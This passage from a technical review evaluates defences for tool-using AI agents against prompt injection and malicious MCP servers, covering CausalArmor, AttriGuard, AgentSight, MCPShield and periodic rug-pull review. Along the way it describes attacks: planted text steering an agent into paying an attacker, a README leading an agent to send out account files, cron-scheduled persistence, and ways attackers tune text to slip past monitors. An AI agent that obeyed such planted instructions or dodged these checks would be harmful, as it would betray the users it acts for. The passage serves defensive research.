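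Adding the language model raised the number of harmless items flagged from 17 to 103 on average, although the paper presents the model as a way to keep false positives low. The headline results for the full system are 98.5% recall (the share of attacks caught), 81.8% precision and 456 milliseconds per item, all averaged over eight language models, some of them very weak. Precision ranged from 62% to 92%. An operator would choose one model, so the results for GPT-4o-mini are more informative than the average.

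Precision also depends on the share of items that are malicious, which was 41% in the test. If it were only 1%, about 6% of the average system's flags would be correct. The test items were tool descriptions, so the results are more relevant to deciding whether to admit a tool than to checking its calls.

Xing and colleagues tuned the first stage sensibly for staged checks. Their initial patterns missed few attacks but flagged too many harmless items. They tightened the patterns until they flagged very few harmless items, accepting that the patterns alone would miss 61% of attacks. Later stages can catch an attack that the patterns miss, but they can't restore a harmless item that the patterns have rejected.

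### Setting the first threshold

The opposite holds when the system blocks a call only if both checks flag it. The second check can release a harmless call that the first wrongly flags, but a harmful call that the first check passes runs without further review. The system's miss rate can therefore never be lower than the first check's, so the operator should choose the first check's threshold based on its miss rate and accept the extra reviews.

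The miss formula shows how strict the first check has to be. If the costlier check releases a share r of the harmful calls it receives, and the operator will tolerate an overall miss rate M, the first check can miss at most

m₁ = (M − r) / (1 − r)

With Claude Code's March release rate of 11%, the filter can miss at most about 4.5% if the overall target is 15%. A target of 10% is impossible, because the reasoning step would release 11% even if the filter flagged everything. Stricter filtering could therefore remove at most about 6 of the 17 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the actions the filter now misses are likely to be subtle ones that are also hard to catch in the reasoning step.

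Confirming a low miss rate takes many harmful examples. A filter that catches all 52 of 52 test actions could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%, an operator needs around 300 harmful examples with no misses. The examples also have to resemble the harm the operator is worried about, since a filter tuned on blatant data leaks may do poorly on overeager deletions.

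Beyond a certain point, lowering the threshold for a second check adds work without catching more harmful calls. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on models with a hidden tendency to make harmful calls, sorts calls into safe, warning and critical. Its fast classifier marked every harmful call in the test as critical, but had a false positive rate of 16.35%. A judge model reduced this to 1.73%. Sending the judge the warning calls too raised the share of calls it reviewed from 42.9% to 63.2%. This added false positives and caught no more attacks, because none of the test attacks was in the warning group. An attacker who could write a harmful call that scored only "warning" would avoid the judge under the narrower setting, so that setting is safe only against attacks like those in the test.

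Some designs use two thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a grading system in which a fast model decides the items it scores very low or very high, and a larger model grades only those in between. Applied to tool calls, this would block obvious attacks without a review, but the larger model would not catch attacks the fast model missed or legitimate calls it blocked. The operator would have to set the lower threshold based on the missed attacks and the upper one based on the blocked legitimate calls. The design also works only if the fast model is good enough to decide many cases. In one test in the guide, where the underlying judge did little better than chance, the system had to escalate more than 92% of items.

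Once the system is running, operators can't use the second check's records to find harmful calls that the first check missed, because those calls never reached the second check. A random sample of passed calls may not include any either. If one call in 1,000 is harmful and the first check misses 5% of those, only about one passed call in 20,000 is harmful, so a sample of several thousand will probably contain none. Operators can learn more by regularly sending known harmful calls through the first check, with execution switched off, and counting how many it passes.

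## Running a deep check only when outside text seems to drive a call

A judge model reviews what the agent is about to do. Another compute-heavy check has a second model rewrite each web page, email or file before the agent reads it, keeping the facts and removing anything that looks like a planted instruction. PromptArmor, a cleaner of this kind, processes every tool result. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *CausalArmor* that always-on cleaning slows the agent and disrupts ordinary work, although most sessions contain no attack. In their AgentDojo tests with Gemini 3 Pro, PromptArmor made ordinary tasks take 1.78 times as long and reduced the number the agent completed from 90 of 97 to 75.

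The evidence for the delay is firmer than the evidence for the spoiled work. Kim and colleagues saw PromptArmor cut completed tasks from 52 of 97 to 40 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 53 to only 50 with the same agent model on 92 of AgentDojo's tasks. The two teams may have set up PromptArmor differently.

Always-on protection doesn't have to be slow, either. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that adjusts the model's internal activity as it reads each tool result, without adding tokens or a second model. It kept benign utility at 93% to 100% on five open-weight models, though utility fell further on some tasks that required reasoning over the adjusted text. Only an operator with access to the model's internals can use it.

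Kim and colleagues' system, CausalArmor, cleans outside text only when the agent proposes a privileged action and some of that text seems to influence the action more than the user's request does.

### Measuring what drives a call

CausalArmor lets all other calls run at once, so an operator has to add web fetches, and any other reads that can leak data, to the list of privileged actions. When the agent proposes a privileged call, a model scores how likely that call is given the full context, then scores it again with one piece of the context removed. Let Y be the proposed call, C the context and X the removed piece, which is either the user's request or a single tool result. The *leave-one-out influence* of X is the drop in the log-probability of Y:

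Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

If the call becomes far less likely without X, then X has a large influence on it. Long calls tend to produce larger differences because they contain more tokens, so CausalArmor divides by the length of the call in tokens, |Y|:

Δ̄(X) = Δ(X) / |Y|

It then compares each tool result S with the user's request U, and flags S if

Δ̄(S) > Δ̄(U) − τ

The operator sets the threshold τ. At τ = 0, CausalArmor flags a tool result only if it has more influence than the request.

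This example returns to the rent task, with planted text in the landlord's notice. The invented scores below are for two 20-token calls the agent might propose.

| Context removed (invented scores) | Payment to attacker: log-probability | Payment to attacker: influence per token | Rent change: log-probability | Rent change: influence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | – | −4 | – |
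| User's request | −6 | 0.10 | −24 | 1.00 |
| Landlord's notice | −44 | 2.00 | −20 | 0.80 |
| List of scheduled payments | −5 | 0.05 | −14 | 0.50 |

At τ = 0, CausalArmor flags the notice when the agent proposes the payment, because 2.00 exceeds 0.10. It lets the rent change through, because neither tool result exceeds 1.00.

Raising τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.3, a tool result needs an influence of only 0.70 to trigger a flag on the rent change, so the notice causes a false alarm. At τ = 0.6, the payment list also causes one. If τ is high enough, CausalArmor cleans every tool result before every privileged call, which is close to always-on cleaning. Lowering τ weakens the test, until it amounts to no defence. At τ = −2, a tool result would need an influence above 2.10 to trigger a flag on the attacker's payment, so the payment goes through.

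Many commercial models don't return the log-probability of text the caller supplies, so CausalArmor computes the scores with a smaller proxy model, Gemma 3 12B. With n tool results in the context, it needs n + 2 scores: one for the full context, one without the request, and one without each result. The scores are independent, so the proxy can compute them in one batch. In their conference slides, *Causal Armor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) put the added delay at about 10% of one call to the agent's model.

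The scores are useful only if the same text influences the proxy and the agent. Earlier research found that small and large models agree closely on leave-one-out influence, but nobody can check this directly for closed models, which is the project's remaining open question according to the slides. Kim and colleagues tested it indirectly by counting how many attacks on Gemini 3 Pro got through with different proxies. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. An attacker who knows which proxy is in use can run it themselves and adjust the planted text until it passes, so Kim and colleagues advise operators to keep the choice secret or change it regularly.

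Scoring one tool result at a time can also miss an attack that plants the same instruction in two results. Removing either result leaves the instruction in the other, so neither may appear to have much influence. Kim and colleagues argue that attacks usually depend on one decisive passage, as they found in AgentDojo's multi-step attacks. They leave scoring groups of results to future work.

### Cleaning the text and masking the reasoning

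Once CausalArmor has flagged a tool result, a larger model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tests) rewrites only that result. This model also receives the user's request and the proposed tool, which should help it distinguish the instruction that prompted the call from facts the user needs. CausalArmor then replaces everything the agent wrote after the first flagged result with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again.

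One test case shows why the agent's earlier reasoning matters. The user told the agent to read the landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely. Planted text claimed the file was in "preview mode" and that the agent had to send a payment to unlock it. The agent accepted this in its written reasoning and looked up the details it needed for the payment. When the experimenters cleaned the file but left that reasoning in place, the agent still sent the money. When they also masked the reasoning, it returned to the rent increase. Across all the tests, attacks succeeded on average 0.29% of the time with the reasoning masked and 1.75% without masking.

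In the published procedure, the agent's new call runs without a second check. If the cleaner misses part of the instruction, nothing else in CausalArmor will stop the call. Scoring the new call too would add little delay, so a builder should probably do it.

### A safety bound that assumes the cleaning works

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task of T steps:

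P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ))

M is the number of malicious tools the agent could call. β is the gap in log-probability between the right call and any malicious one when the flagged text is removed entirely. γ is the further margin by which the cleaned text favours the right call. Together, the two gaps make each malicious call at most exp(−(β + γ)) times as likely as the right one, and summing over the tools and steps gives the limit.

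With T = 10 steps and M = 5 malicious tools, β + γ = 8 gives a limit of about 1.7% on the probability. But β + γ = 3 gives a limit of about 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The limit falls below 1 only when β + γ exceeds 3.9.

Kim and colleagues don't estimate the size of either margin. They cite the agents' high benign utility as evidence that β is positive, but that utility is an average over tasks, and β has to hold at the worst step. For γ, they show that flagged text had much less influence after cleaning.

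The larger problem is that the formula assumes the cleaning succeeded, since that is what a positive γ means, and this is what an operator would want the formula to prove. It also assumes that detection succeeded, because CausalArmor never cleans text that passes the margin test. M counts tools, although a single payment tool can make many different harmful payments.

### How CausalArmor performed

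The case for CausalArmor therefore depends on its test results. On AgentDojo, Kim and colleagues used the standard attack text and two new texts that Gemini 3 Pro wrote after seeing where the standard one had failed. The last column gives the highest attack success rate among the three texts.

| Agent | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Time on ordinary tasks | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
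| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 1.00× | 32.5% |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 2.44× | 0.6% |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30× | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.4% | 1.00× | 19.0% |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 2.20× | 0.0% |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27× | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 1.00× | 8.9% |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78× | 0.3% |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22× | 0.1% |

CausalArmor was about as secure as PromptArmor, but it was faster and interfered less with ordinary tasks. Kim and colleagues describe its utility as close to that of an undefended agent. This is a little generous, since the two stronger agents completed 6 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks with it than without it.

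Ordinary tasks also took 22% to 30% longer, which is more than scoring alone would explain, because scoring adds only about 10% of one model call and runs only before privileged actions. The rest of the delay presumably came from cleaning text and asking the agent to choose again, which would mean the test was raising flags when there was no attack.

Near-zero attack success on AgentDojo's fixed attack texts has also become less informative as models have improved. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), only 0.2% of 935 such attacks succeeded against a GPT-5.2 agent with no added defence, compared with 49.1% of attacks that injected misleading data instead of instructions.

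Kim and colleagues' second benchmark, DoomArena, is harder. In its simulated shop, a model playing the attacker reads the conversation and rewrites the product catalogue in response. Against Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor cut attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 73.6% undefended, and took 1.38 times as long. PiGuard, a small trained classifier, let 5.6% of attacks succeed but cut task completion to 55.1%.

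This is better evidence than the AgentDojo figures, but the attacker adapted to the conversation, not to CausalArmor's scoring. The published comparison also leaves out PromptArmor, so it can't show whether selective cleaning reduces security against a stronger attacker.

### Replaying every call with weakened text

AttriGuard, the system from He and colleagues, also tries to find out whether outside text caused a call, but it tests every proposed call and needs no log-probabilities. It works in four steps:

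1. The agent proposes a call as usual, from the full text of everything it has read.
2. A helper model rewrites the tool results to weaken their hold on the agent. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a remark that the text calls for one to be sent. A stricter setting also removes claims that one action is necessary for another.
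3. The agent's model chooses again from the weakened results. Its earlier actions stay the same in this replay, so that small differences in planning don't build up.
4. If the replay produces the same call, the original call runs. If the replay never uses that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it uses the tool with different arguments, a judge model decides.

A blocked call returns an empty result with a warning to keep to the user's task. A related system, *AgentSentry* (2026), also varies the request. It replays a step with either the original or a masked request, and with either the original or cleaned tool results.

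He and colleagues tested a simpler design in which the agent always works from the weakened text. Benign utility was 61.8%, compared with 70.6% for the full design. The percentages fit a set of 34 tasks, so the gap would be only about three tasks, but it is consistent with the complaint that always-on cleaning removes details the agent needs.

No attack succeeded against AttriGuard in the main AgentDojo tests, which covered four models and four fixed attack texts. He et al. then gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, feedback on which calls it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 4 cases (6.6%) when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 6 (9.8%) on Llama 3.3 70B. Against PromptArmor, it succeeded in 29.5% of cases on Gemini and 41.0% on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini didn't help it against AttriGuard. With so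 few cases, the attacker's true success rate against AttriGuard on Gemini could be from about 2% to 16%, but the advantage over PromptArmor is too large to be chance.

All the successful attacks got the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker had reduced the planted text to a hint that more information was available there, which a helpful agent might follow even in weakened form. CausalArmor wouldn't check that visit unless the operator had listed web fetches as privileged.

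AttriGuard did much worse on Agent Security Bench, where average attack success with the defence on ranged from 17% to 52%, depending on the model. He et al. explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it. That probably accounts for some of the remaining attack success, but they don't say how much.

Replaying every call nearly tripled the average time per task during attacks, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 with Llama. The agent's input tokens doubled with Llama but barely changed with Gemini, where blocking an attack early saved the tokens the agent would have used to carry it out. These counts leave out the helper model's tokens, so total use is higher. He and colleagues don't report times without attacks, so their results can't be compared directly with CausalArmor's 1.22× to 1.30×.

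Long tasks also create more chances for the replay to differ from a legitimate call. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can need up to 18 calls, Llama's benign utility fell by about 20 percentage points. He et al. suggest asking the user about flagged calls instead of blocking them.

### When the user wants the agent to follow outside text

Both systems treat strong influence from outside text as a sign of attack, but users often want that influence. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without supplying her account number. The agent has to look up the number, so the payment depends heavily on what the banking tool returns, even though the user authorised every part of the payment.

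Ahad and colleagues built 24 pairs of cases in which the agent makes the same authorised call, but a necessary value comes from the user in one case and from an honest tool in the other. They scored the calls with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure because the original code wasn't available. Moving the value to the tool made the call look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with both models they used for scoring. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A threshold lenient enough to avoid every false flag missed most of the unauthorised actions.

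Existing benchmark tasks show a similar pattern. Among 29 legitimate privileged calls, the user's request had the most influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% where the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, but the finding casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' premise that the request normally dominates when there is no attack. The finding also fits the unexplained delay in their results.

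A false flag does less damage in CausalArmor than in a system that blocks calls, because the cleaner is told to keep relevant facts, so Alice's account number should survive. The outcome is less certain when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the document. In the landlord case, the cleaner kept the rent increase, which the notice stated as a fact. If the notice had instead told the tenant to pay into a new account, a cleaner that removes instructions might have deleted the one the user wanted the agent to follow.

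Tasks that involve choosing something are also a problem for CausalArmor's test. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) points out that when a user asks an agent to pick from a catalogue, the catalogue outweighs the request in every decision, honest or not, because the request names no candidate. The test would then flag the catalogue every time, whether or not someone had tampered with it.

AttriGuard does not aim to stop attacks in the clearest cases of delegation, such as a to-do list that an attacker can edit, or attacks that only change what the agent says. He et al. removed 62 of 944 AgentDojo test cases for these reasons. Partial delegation remains in scope, but the protection is limited. Suppose the user wants an email to go to Alice if a web page is in English and otherwise to Bob. AttriGuard should block an email to Carol, but an attacker can still direct the email to Bob by changing the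 page's language.

Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard on their matched cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge was stricter with the unauthorised actions it saw, but 57.5% of all unauthorised actions passed without reaching the judge because the replay had produced the same call. In live runs on 14 tasks with conflicting outside text, however, AttriGuard cut unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. The matched cases were built to be difficult, so they show that the signal can fail badly, but not how often it would in normal use.

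Standard benchmarks miss much of this problem. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Each of the 60 tasks in their own benchmark requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checking out. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53% of these tasks. It completed 10% with PIGuard, none with CaMeL, and 8% with the tool filter, which maintains high utility on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues didn't test CausalArmor or AttriGuard, so it is unclear how either would do on such tasks.

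Wording alone often doesn't show which instructions to follow. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause, with no telltale phrases such as "ignore all instructions". A trained injection detector did little better than chance at telling them apart.

Influence scores can still help by narrowing what a more careful check has to read. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's attention to find the short passages that most affected a call. A monitor model then reads them alongside the user's task and a list of rules, one of which exempts instructions necessary for that task. On AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 22% to at most 1%, while benign utility fell from 73% to 71%.

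Ahad and colleagues found a much larger loss of utility in their own test of AgentWatcher. It cut the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but utility fell from 60% to 28%. The monitor could tell authorised from unauthorised actions when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but flagged both when the two conflicted.

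## Tracing what a tool does and revising trust in it

Every check so far examines text, whether the tool's description, the agent's call or the tool's result. A dishonest tool can do harm that appears in none of these, as when the weather server from the first section also reads the user's password file. Runtime tracing records what a program does as it runs, including the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. The log would therefore show that the server opened the password file, regardless of what the server reported.

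### Recording system calls

A program must ask the operating system's kernel to open a file or a network connection, using a request called a system call. Recording these calls produces a log that doesn't depend on the program's own reports. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for coding agents with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. Its tracer also hooks the encryption library the agent uses to communicate with its model, so it can read the prompts and responses in plain text.

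AgentSight then has to work out which system calls followed from which model response. It uses three clues: which process started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and whether a filename, address or command in the response reappears in a system call. A second model reads the combined trace and reports anything suspicious.

In one test, the experimenters told an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent then used a command disguised as a build step to read a file listing the machine's user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. This single demonstration gives no error rate. The verdict also came after the file had left the machine,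 because AgentSight only observes the agent's actions and doesn't block them.

Tracing slowed the agent only slightly. Over three tasks, the added time ranged from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code, with an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured AgentSight again on another machine and found 1.7% to 4.5%. Both teams ran each task only a few times, and model response times vary, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. In the second study, for example, the agent ran 0.1% faster with one stripped-down tracer than with no tracing.

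AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants. This covers an MCP server that the client launches, but not one that was already running. It also misses harm that the agent leaves for another program to carry out. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a hijacked agent writes a malicious script and schedules it with cron, the Linux program that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, after the agent has exited, cron runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight would miss this connection because cron doesn't descend from the agent and an hour is far outside a half-second window.

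AgentLoupe deals with this by labeling whatever the agent touches. When the model's response leads the agent to write a file, the file's label identifies the exchange with the model. Any process that later opens the file inherits the label, so AgentLoupe can trace the connection to the attacker back to the exchange that caused it. It traced the cron attack this way, as well as one in which an agent wrote an instruction into a project file and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or get lost.

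Even in a full log, a request to write a file proves only an attempt, as Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTriage*. To conclude that the write happened, their system needs a recorded result with the same call identifier. It also does not infer cause from closeness in time or similar wording, which are two of AgentSight's three clues. When required evidence is missing, it reports the outcome as unknown. Using fixed code and no model, AgentTriage got every required part of the diagnosis right in 86% of 120 test cases. Timing and wording may be enough to point an investigator to a suspicious event, but they are weak grounds for banning a server automatically.

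### Confining the tool while it runs

An operator can combine tracing with a sandbox, so that the software that logs a forbidden action also stops it. MCPShield, the system by Zhou and colleagues, does this for servers that have passed its test calls:

1. The sandbox starts with no permitted network domains and no permitted file paths. The operator can add some, and a model lists the domains that the particular call needs.
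2. The server runs inside the sandbox, which blocks anything outside the granted scope. MCPShield logs each file read or write, outgoing request and new process, and records whether it was within scope.
3. If any event violates the policy, MCPShield rejects the call immediately. If all the events are clearly allowed, it accepts the call without consulting a model.
4. In the remaining cases, a model reads the events along with the tool's name and arguments, and decides whether they are suspicious.

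For the weather tool, a request to the forecasting service would pass, and a read of the password file would lead to rejection. A new helper process might go to the model for review, since both legitimate and malicious tools sometimes start one. The paper's appendix gives the model a wider role, where it also checks for permitted events that look unnecessary. A builder has to choose between this and the narrower role, which takes less computation but lets through any misuse of a file or domain that the tool is allowed to reach.

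The quality of the granted scope depends on the model that writes it. According to the published prompt, the model's input includes events the server has already produced when it lists the domains the call needs. If those events include a connection to an unfamiliar address, the model may be more likely to list that address as needed. Fixing the list when the operator admits the server would avoid this, but it would take more work for tools that visit many sites.

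A sandbox that limits domains would also miss some attacks. It would have let postmark-mcp's blind copies through, because they could be detected only from the content of the outgoing messages. Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight hooks the agent's encryption library, but only to read conversations with the model. Hooking the server's library in the same way might reveal the content of its outgoing messages.

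MCPShield's tracing may have another gap. Its test configuration sets the trace mode to "py", which suggests that it hooks the Python interpreter rather than the kernel. If so, it would need separate hooks to trace a server written in JavaScript or a compiled program started by a Python server, whereas kernel tracing works for any language.

Finally, rejecting a call doesn't undo what the server already did within its scope. If a tool sends an email and then tries to read a forbidden file, the sandbox can stop the read, but the email has already been sent.

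### Tracing the agent's own decisions

A trace of the agent can also serve as a check before the next call. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, treat the record of an agent's prompts, written reasoning, calls and results as if it were a computer program. They turn it into a *dependence graph*, which software engineers use to show which parts of a program affect which others. AgentArmor updates the graph as the agent works and checks it before each tool runs:

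1. Code splits the proposed call into a tool name and its arguments, and adds each to the graph.
2. A model names the earlier prompts or results that led the agent to choose this tool, and those that supplied each argument. If a user asks for a reminder to everyone attending a meeting, the choice of the email tool depends on the user's request, while the addresses depend on the result of a lookup.
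3. A registry adds effects that the agent's record doesn't show. For a tool that copies a code repository, for instance, it states that the call creates a local folder.
4. Code passes two labels along the graph, one for how confidential each item is and one for how far it can be trusted. An item with several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them.
5. If confidential data would flow somewhere less protected, or untrusted data would influence something that requires trust, AgentArmor stops the run.

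AgentArmor's graph tracks influence more finely than Microsoft's FIDES, which labels the whole context. An untrusted email in the agent's context affects AgentArmor's check of a later call only if the graph connects the two. On AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut attack success from 41% to 3%, while the agent completed 72% of ordinary tasks, compared with 73% undefended. AgentArmor took 20.9 seconds to run, about 70% of it spent building the graph, compared with 11.2 seconds for Progent's access rules and 46.7 for CaMeL.

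Step 2 is the weak point, because a model has to guess what influenced another model. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists AgentArmor among the defences that rely on a language model to recover these links. If the model overlooks a link between planted text and a payment, the code in steps 4 and 5 cannot follow it. Most of AgentArmor's recorded failures, however, come from delegated tasks, such as following AgentDojo's landlord notice. Operators can forbid such delegation, which stops more attacks but also breaks legitimate tasks.

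AgentArmor does little against a tool attacker, because its threat model assumes that tools behave as specified and excludes any tool that misreports its output. An operator could compare AgentArmor's registry, which records what each tool is supposed to do, with a system-call trace of what the tool did, and flag, say, a repository tool that also reads saved passwords. Neither AgentArmor nor AgentSight includes that comparison.

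### What an operator can see of local and remote tools

All this depends on where the tool runs. The table compares a server on the operator's own machine with one that a third party hosts.

| Evidence | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Description, arguments and returned result | Visible | Visible |
| The code that runs | Visible, and the operator can fix the version | Hidden |
| Files opened and processes started | Visible with a sandbox or kernel tracer | Hidden |
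| Addresses the server contacts | Visible | Hidden |
| Content of its outgoing messages | Visible only if the tracer can read it before encryption | Hidden |
| Changes to the user's online accounts | Only through the records of the service concerned | Only through the records of the service concerned |

Published source code doesn't reliably show what a remote server does with data. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which tested live internet servers, warns that a deployed server may differ from its registry entry because of an older or newer version, added wrapper software or the host's own settings. Live tests can uncover weaknesses in what a remote server accepts and returns, but they can't show what it does with the data afterwards.

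For a remote tool, the operator can control what to send, check what comes back, and look for effects elsewhere. An email provider's log of sent messages, for example, would list a blind copy that the tool did not report. Some local servers count as remote for most purposes because they only pass each request on to a company's online service. Tracing one of these would show a single connection to the expected address, but not what the service did with the request.

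### Reviewing a server every few calls

A sandbox judges each call separately, but a rug pull is a change over many calls. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists several ways a server can change after passing a review. It can replace its description, move to an address the attacker controls, gain a backdoor behind the same interface or load a compromised dependency. It can also change in steps too small to raise an alarm. Pinning can catch several of these changes on a local server if someone reviews each update. It can't catch a server that contained harmful code from the start and waits until a later call to run it, because nothing in the package changes.

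MCPShield periodically reviews each server's record. After every call, it saves a summary of the tool, the observed side effects and the output. The first B calls (5 by default) form a baseline of normal behaviour. After that, a model compares recent calls with the baseline every K calls (3 by default).

The model scores the drift from 1 to 5, gives a reason and picks from a fixed list of 11 signals, such as a new domain, a sensitive file read or a request for an API key (a credential for an online service). Its instructions state that change alone isn't malicious, since legitimate servers also gain tools and move to new domains. The model should give a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. MCPShield rejects the server if the score is high enough. The threshold was 4 in the tests, but the paper doesn't make clear whether a score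 of 4 leads to rejection or only a 5 does.

Suppose an email server works honestly for eight calls and then starts copying every message to an attacker, in a way that the sandbox allows. If the first review comes K calls after the baseline, MCPShield reviews the server after calls 8, 11, 14 and so on. The review after call 8 finds nothing. Calls 9, 10 and 11 each leak a message before the next review. The number of leaks depends on when the server turns:

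| First harmful call | Next review | Harmful calls by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | After call 8 | 4 |
| 6 | After call 8 | 3 |
| 8 | After call 8 | 1 |
| 9 | After call 11 | 3 |
| 10 | After call 11 | 2 |
| 11 | After call 11 | 1 |

Once the baseline is complete, between 1 and K harmful calls run before the next review, or (K + 1)/2 on average if the server is equally likely to turn at any point. That is 2 calls for K = 3. If each review has a probability m of missing the change, and the misses are independent, the average number of harmful calls rises to

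(K + 1)/2 + K × m/(1 − m)

With K = 3 and a review that misses half the time, that makes 5 harmful calls. Reviewing after every call would cut the minimum delay to one call but triple the number of reviews. Even one call may be too many if the leaked message contains a password-reset link. Periodic review only limits how long harm continues, so privileged actions need a check that can stop the first harmful call. An operator could also start an extra review after a software update or the first contact with a new domain.

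Another problem with the first row of the table is that the harmful fifth call is part of the baseline. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) note in *TrustShiftProbe* that an attacker who waits leaves a clean record for later comparison, while one who attacks immediately can make the harmful behaviour look normal. Anyone who installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 would have had a baseline in which every email carried a blind copy. MCPShield's reviewer also considers the tool's description, so it might still flag the copy, but only if the log showed it.

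Zhou and colleagues also propose letting users opt in to publishing a compact signature of a malicious server, along with the evidence of drift, so that others can compare their own server's behaviour with the community's record. This could protect people who haven't yet reached call 9. But a false report could get an honest competitor banned, and a malicious author might avoid a signature by republishing the server under another name. The published experiments don't measure how much sharing helps.

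### How MCPShield performed

Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers with six agent models. On average, agents withstood 10.05% of the servers without MCPShield and 95.30% with it. The servers came from six suites of 10 to 18 each, so a single server can move one model's result on a suite by as much as ten percentage points, and the average gives every suite equal weight. The study compares MCPShield only with an undefended agent, so the results don't show how much it adds to an ordinary sandbox.

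The table shows the results for each model. The overall averages are calculated from the published figures for each suite, and the three middle columns give the share of rug pulls that each stage caught.

| Model | Servers stopped, average of all suites | Rug pulls caught by test calls | Rug pulls caught during a call | Rug pulls caught at a later review | Benign servers denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
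| GPT-4o-mini | 90.7% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 1.4% | 2.35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 14.6% | 54.2% | 26.7% | 3.21% |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8% | 2.4% | 58.3% | 17.9% | 3.53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.6% | 33.8% | 46.3% | 17.5% | 18.82% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 91.4% | 22.4% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 12.06% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98.1% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 29.41% |

MCPShield caught 79% to 98% of the rug pulls, depending on the model, while undefended agents withstood none. The sandbox and its event log caught the most with every model except GPT-4o-mini. The later review caught 1% to 27%, all of them servers that had passed the two earlier stages. The other five suites ran without this review, so the evidence for its value comes from 16 rug-pull patterns.

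Some of these catches came after harm had begun. The total for each model roughly equals the sum of its catches at the three stages, so a server rejected at a later review counts as stopped, even though the review covers only completed calls. For rug pulls, the percentages therefore measure detection more than prevention.

With GPT-4o-mini, MCPShield rejected 55% of rug pulls at admission, when it makes test calls. This is surprising because a server that turns malicious only after several calls should look harmless at that stage. Ordinary false alarms can't explain the result, since the same model denied only 2.35% of benign servers. The paper gives no reason for it. Perhaps the test calls counted towards the number needed to trigger the switch, or some servers' descriptions showed signs of the attack. If a patient attacker avoided whatever exposed those servers, the later stages would have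 to catch more of the attacks.

The rate of false denials varies far more between models than the detection rate does. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that MCPShield doesn't depend on refusing too much is fair for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, but Qwen3 denied 29.41% of benign servers on average. Most of the published percentages are consistent with a set of just 17 benign servers, which would mean Qwen3 denied between 3 and 6 of them in each of five runs. With so few servers, even the lowest rates are uncertain, since a rate of 2.35% is about two wrong denials in 85 checks. Still, Gemini 3 Flash stopped as many malicious servers as Qwen3 with about a ninth of the false denials. An operator should therefore compare several models on servers known to be honest before choosing one.

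### Servers that start giving false answers

Some rug pulls leave no side effect to trace, because the harm is in the answer. A finance tool might report real prices for the wrong company. TrustShiftProbe, a benchmark by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, has 360 tests of this general kind. In each test, the server returns correct answers until a preset or random point, then withholds data, falsifies it or tries to get the agent to leak something. Across six agent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received a manipulated answer.

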